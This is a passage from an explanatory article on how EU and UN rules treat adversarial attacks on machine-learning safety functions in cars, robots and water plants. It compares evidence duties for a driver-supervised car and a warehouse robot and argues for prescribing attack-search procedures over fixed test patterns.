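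The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to uses listed in the Act itself, including AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A model that warns a waterworks of an overflow could qualify, but a detector meant only to find cyber intruders probably would not, because a recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. That exclusion could cover some of the attack detectors tested on the SWaT water plant. A design already on the market by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its maker changes it significantly.

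The Omnibus also narrows which factory models count as safety components. AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A model that checks for scratches is therefore outside the high-risk rules, but one that inspects welds on vehicle frames is harder to classify.

### Robots under two other EU laws

Until 19 January 2027, new robots fall under the Machinery Directive, which does not mention machine learning. The Machinery Regulation then replaces it and requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. A printed shirt that hides a worker from a robot's camera could be such an attempt, but the regulation does not specify how to test for it. The regulation excludes road vehicles but covers machinery mounted on them.

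An independent body has to assess any machine learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. It is not entirely clear whether that term covers models that stop learning before sale, as most do. A manufacturer that reads it narrowly might assess such a model itself.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to assess cyber risks, test security regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. It excludes type-approved cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The duty also applies to robots sold before then, but not to vulnerabilities that researchers have only demonstrated.

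Under the Omnibus, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the manufacturer's declaration covers that part's requirements. A conventional penetration test would not be enough to support that declaration if adversarial examples are a relevant risk. It is still undecided whether the new machinery rules will include the same provision.

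### A car and a robot compared

The table shows the main evidence a manufacturer needs in the EU for a car that brakes for stop signs while a driver supervises, and for the box-carrying robot that slows down when its model detects a person. Dates in brackets mark duties that have not started.

| | Car | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Certificates for managing cybersecurity and updates | Procedures for handling vulnerabilities (December 2027) |
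| Risk assessment | Threats in the UN annex and other relevant risks | Injuries, plus foreseeable malicious attempts (January 2027) |
| Tests | Results for the car's security measures | Results for the safety functions, plus security tests (December 2027) |
| Evidence specific to AI attacks | None required by name | Evidence reflecting Article 15 (August 2028) |
| After sale | Yearly reports to the authority | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
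| Check before sale | Approval authority or its technical service | Independent body for a learned safety function (January 2027, if "self-evolving"), the maker for most other duties |

Today an outside authority checks the car much more closely than the robot, but from 2028 the robot's manufacturer may have to provide more specific evidence about attacks on its model. If the car drove itself without supervision, its maker would also need a safety case that an authority accepts.

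The manufacturer's duties for the robot depend on what the model does. If the model only finds boxes and a conventional scanner protects people, the model performs no safety function, and the manufacturer can usually do its own assessment of the machine. The scanner must then prevent injuries even if someone fools the model.

### Should the law prescribe attack tests?

Fixed tests would make products easier to compare. Two authorities could apply the same attack to two cars, and a manufacturer couldn't avoid a difficult attack by rating it as unlikely. Small companies would also know what they have to achieve. Article 15 encourages benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but its paragraph on benchmarks doesn't mention cybersecurity.

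But a fixed pattern soon stops representing what an attacker can do. For example, a regulator that prescribed the original RP₂ pattern would have passed the simulated car that the redesigned pattern defeated. Developers can also train on published patterns, just as they seem to have tuned inspection models to the MVTec dataset. The shared repository that *Lost in Vagueness* proposes would help keep tests up to date, but developers could train on the updated tests too.

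A manufacturer can exploit a fixed test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a car passes if it causes no violations in 20 runs. A model that causes a violation in 10% of runs has about a 12% chance of passing (0.9²⁰). If the manufacturer tries five equally poor versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%.

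Others want to regulate how companies work. A presentation to a UN working group proposed an AI management system that would govern data and model development with organisational processes rather than technical requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such rules would date more slowly, but a company could document every step and still choose weak attacks for its tests. The motoring federation FIA supports the new UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

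It is better to prescribe how to search for attack patterns than to fix the patterns themselves. A rule could specify the attacker's access and computing time, the distances and speeds, the number of runs and a system-level success criterion. The authority would compute new patterns for each model version and keep them secret until the test. Results would be less comparable, because a skilled team finds stronger attacks, and authorities would need machine learning experts as well as cybersecurity staff. They would also need the model's parameters for a white-box test. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to share enough confidential information for the authority's checks, so a carmaker could not refuse to provide the parameters just because the model is a trade secret.
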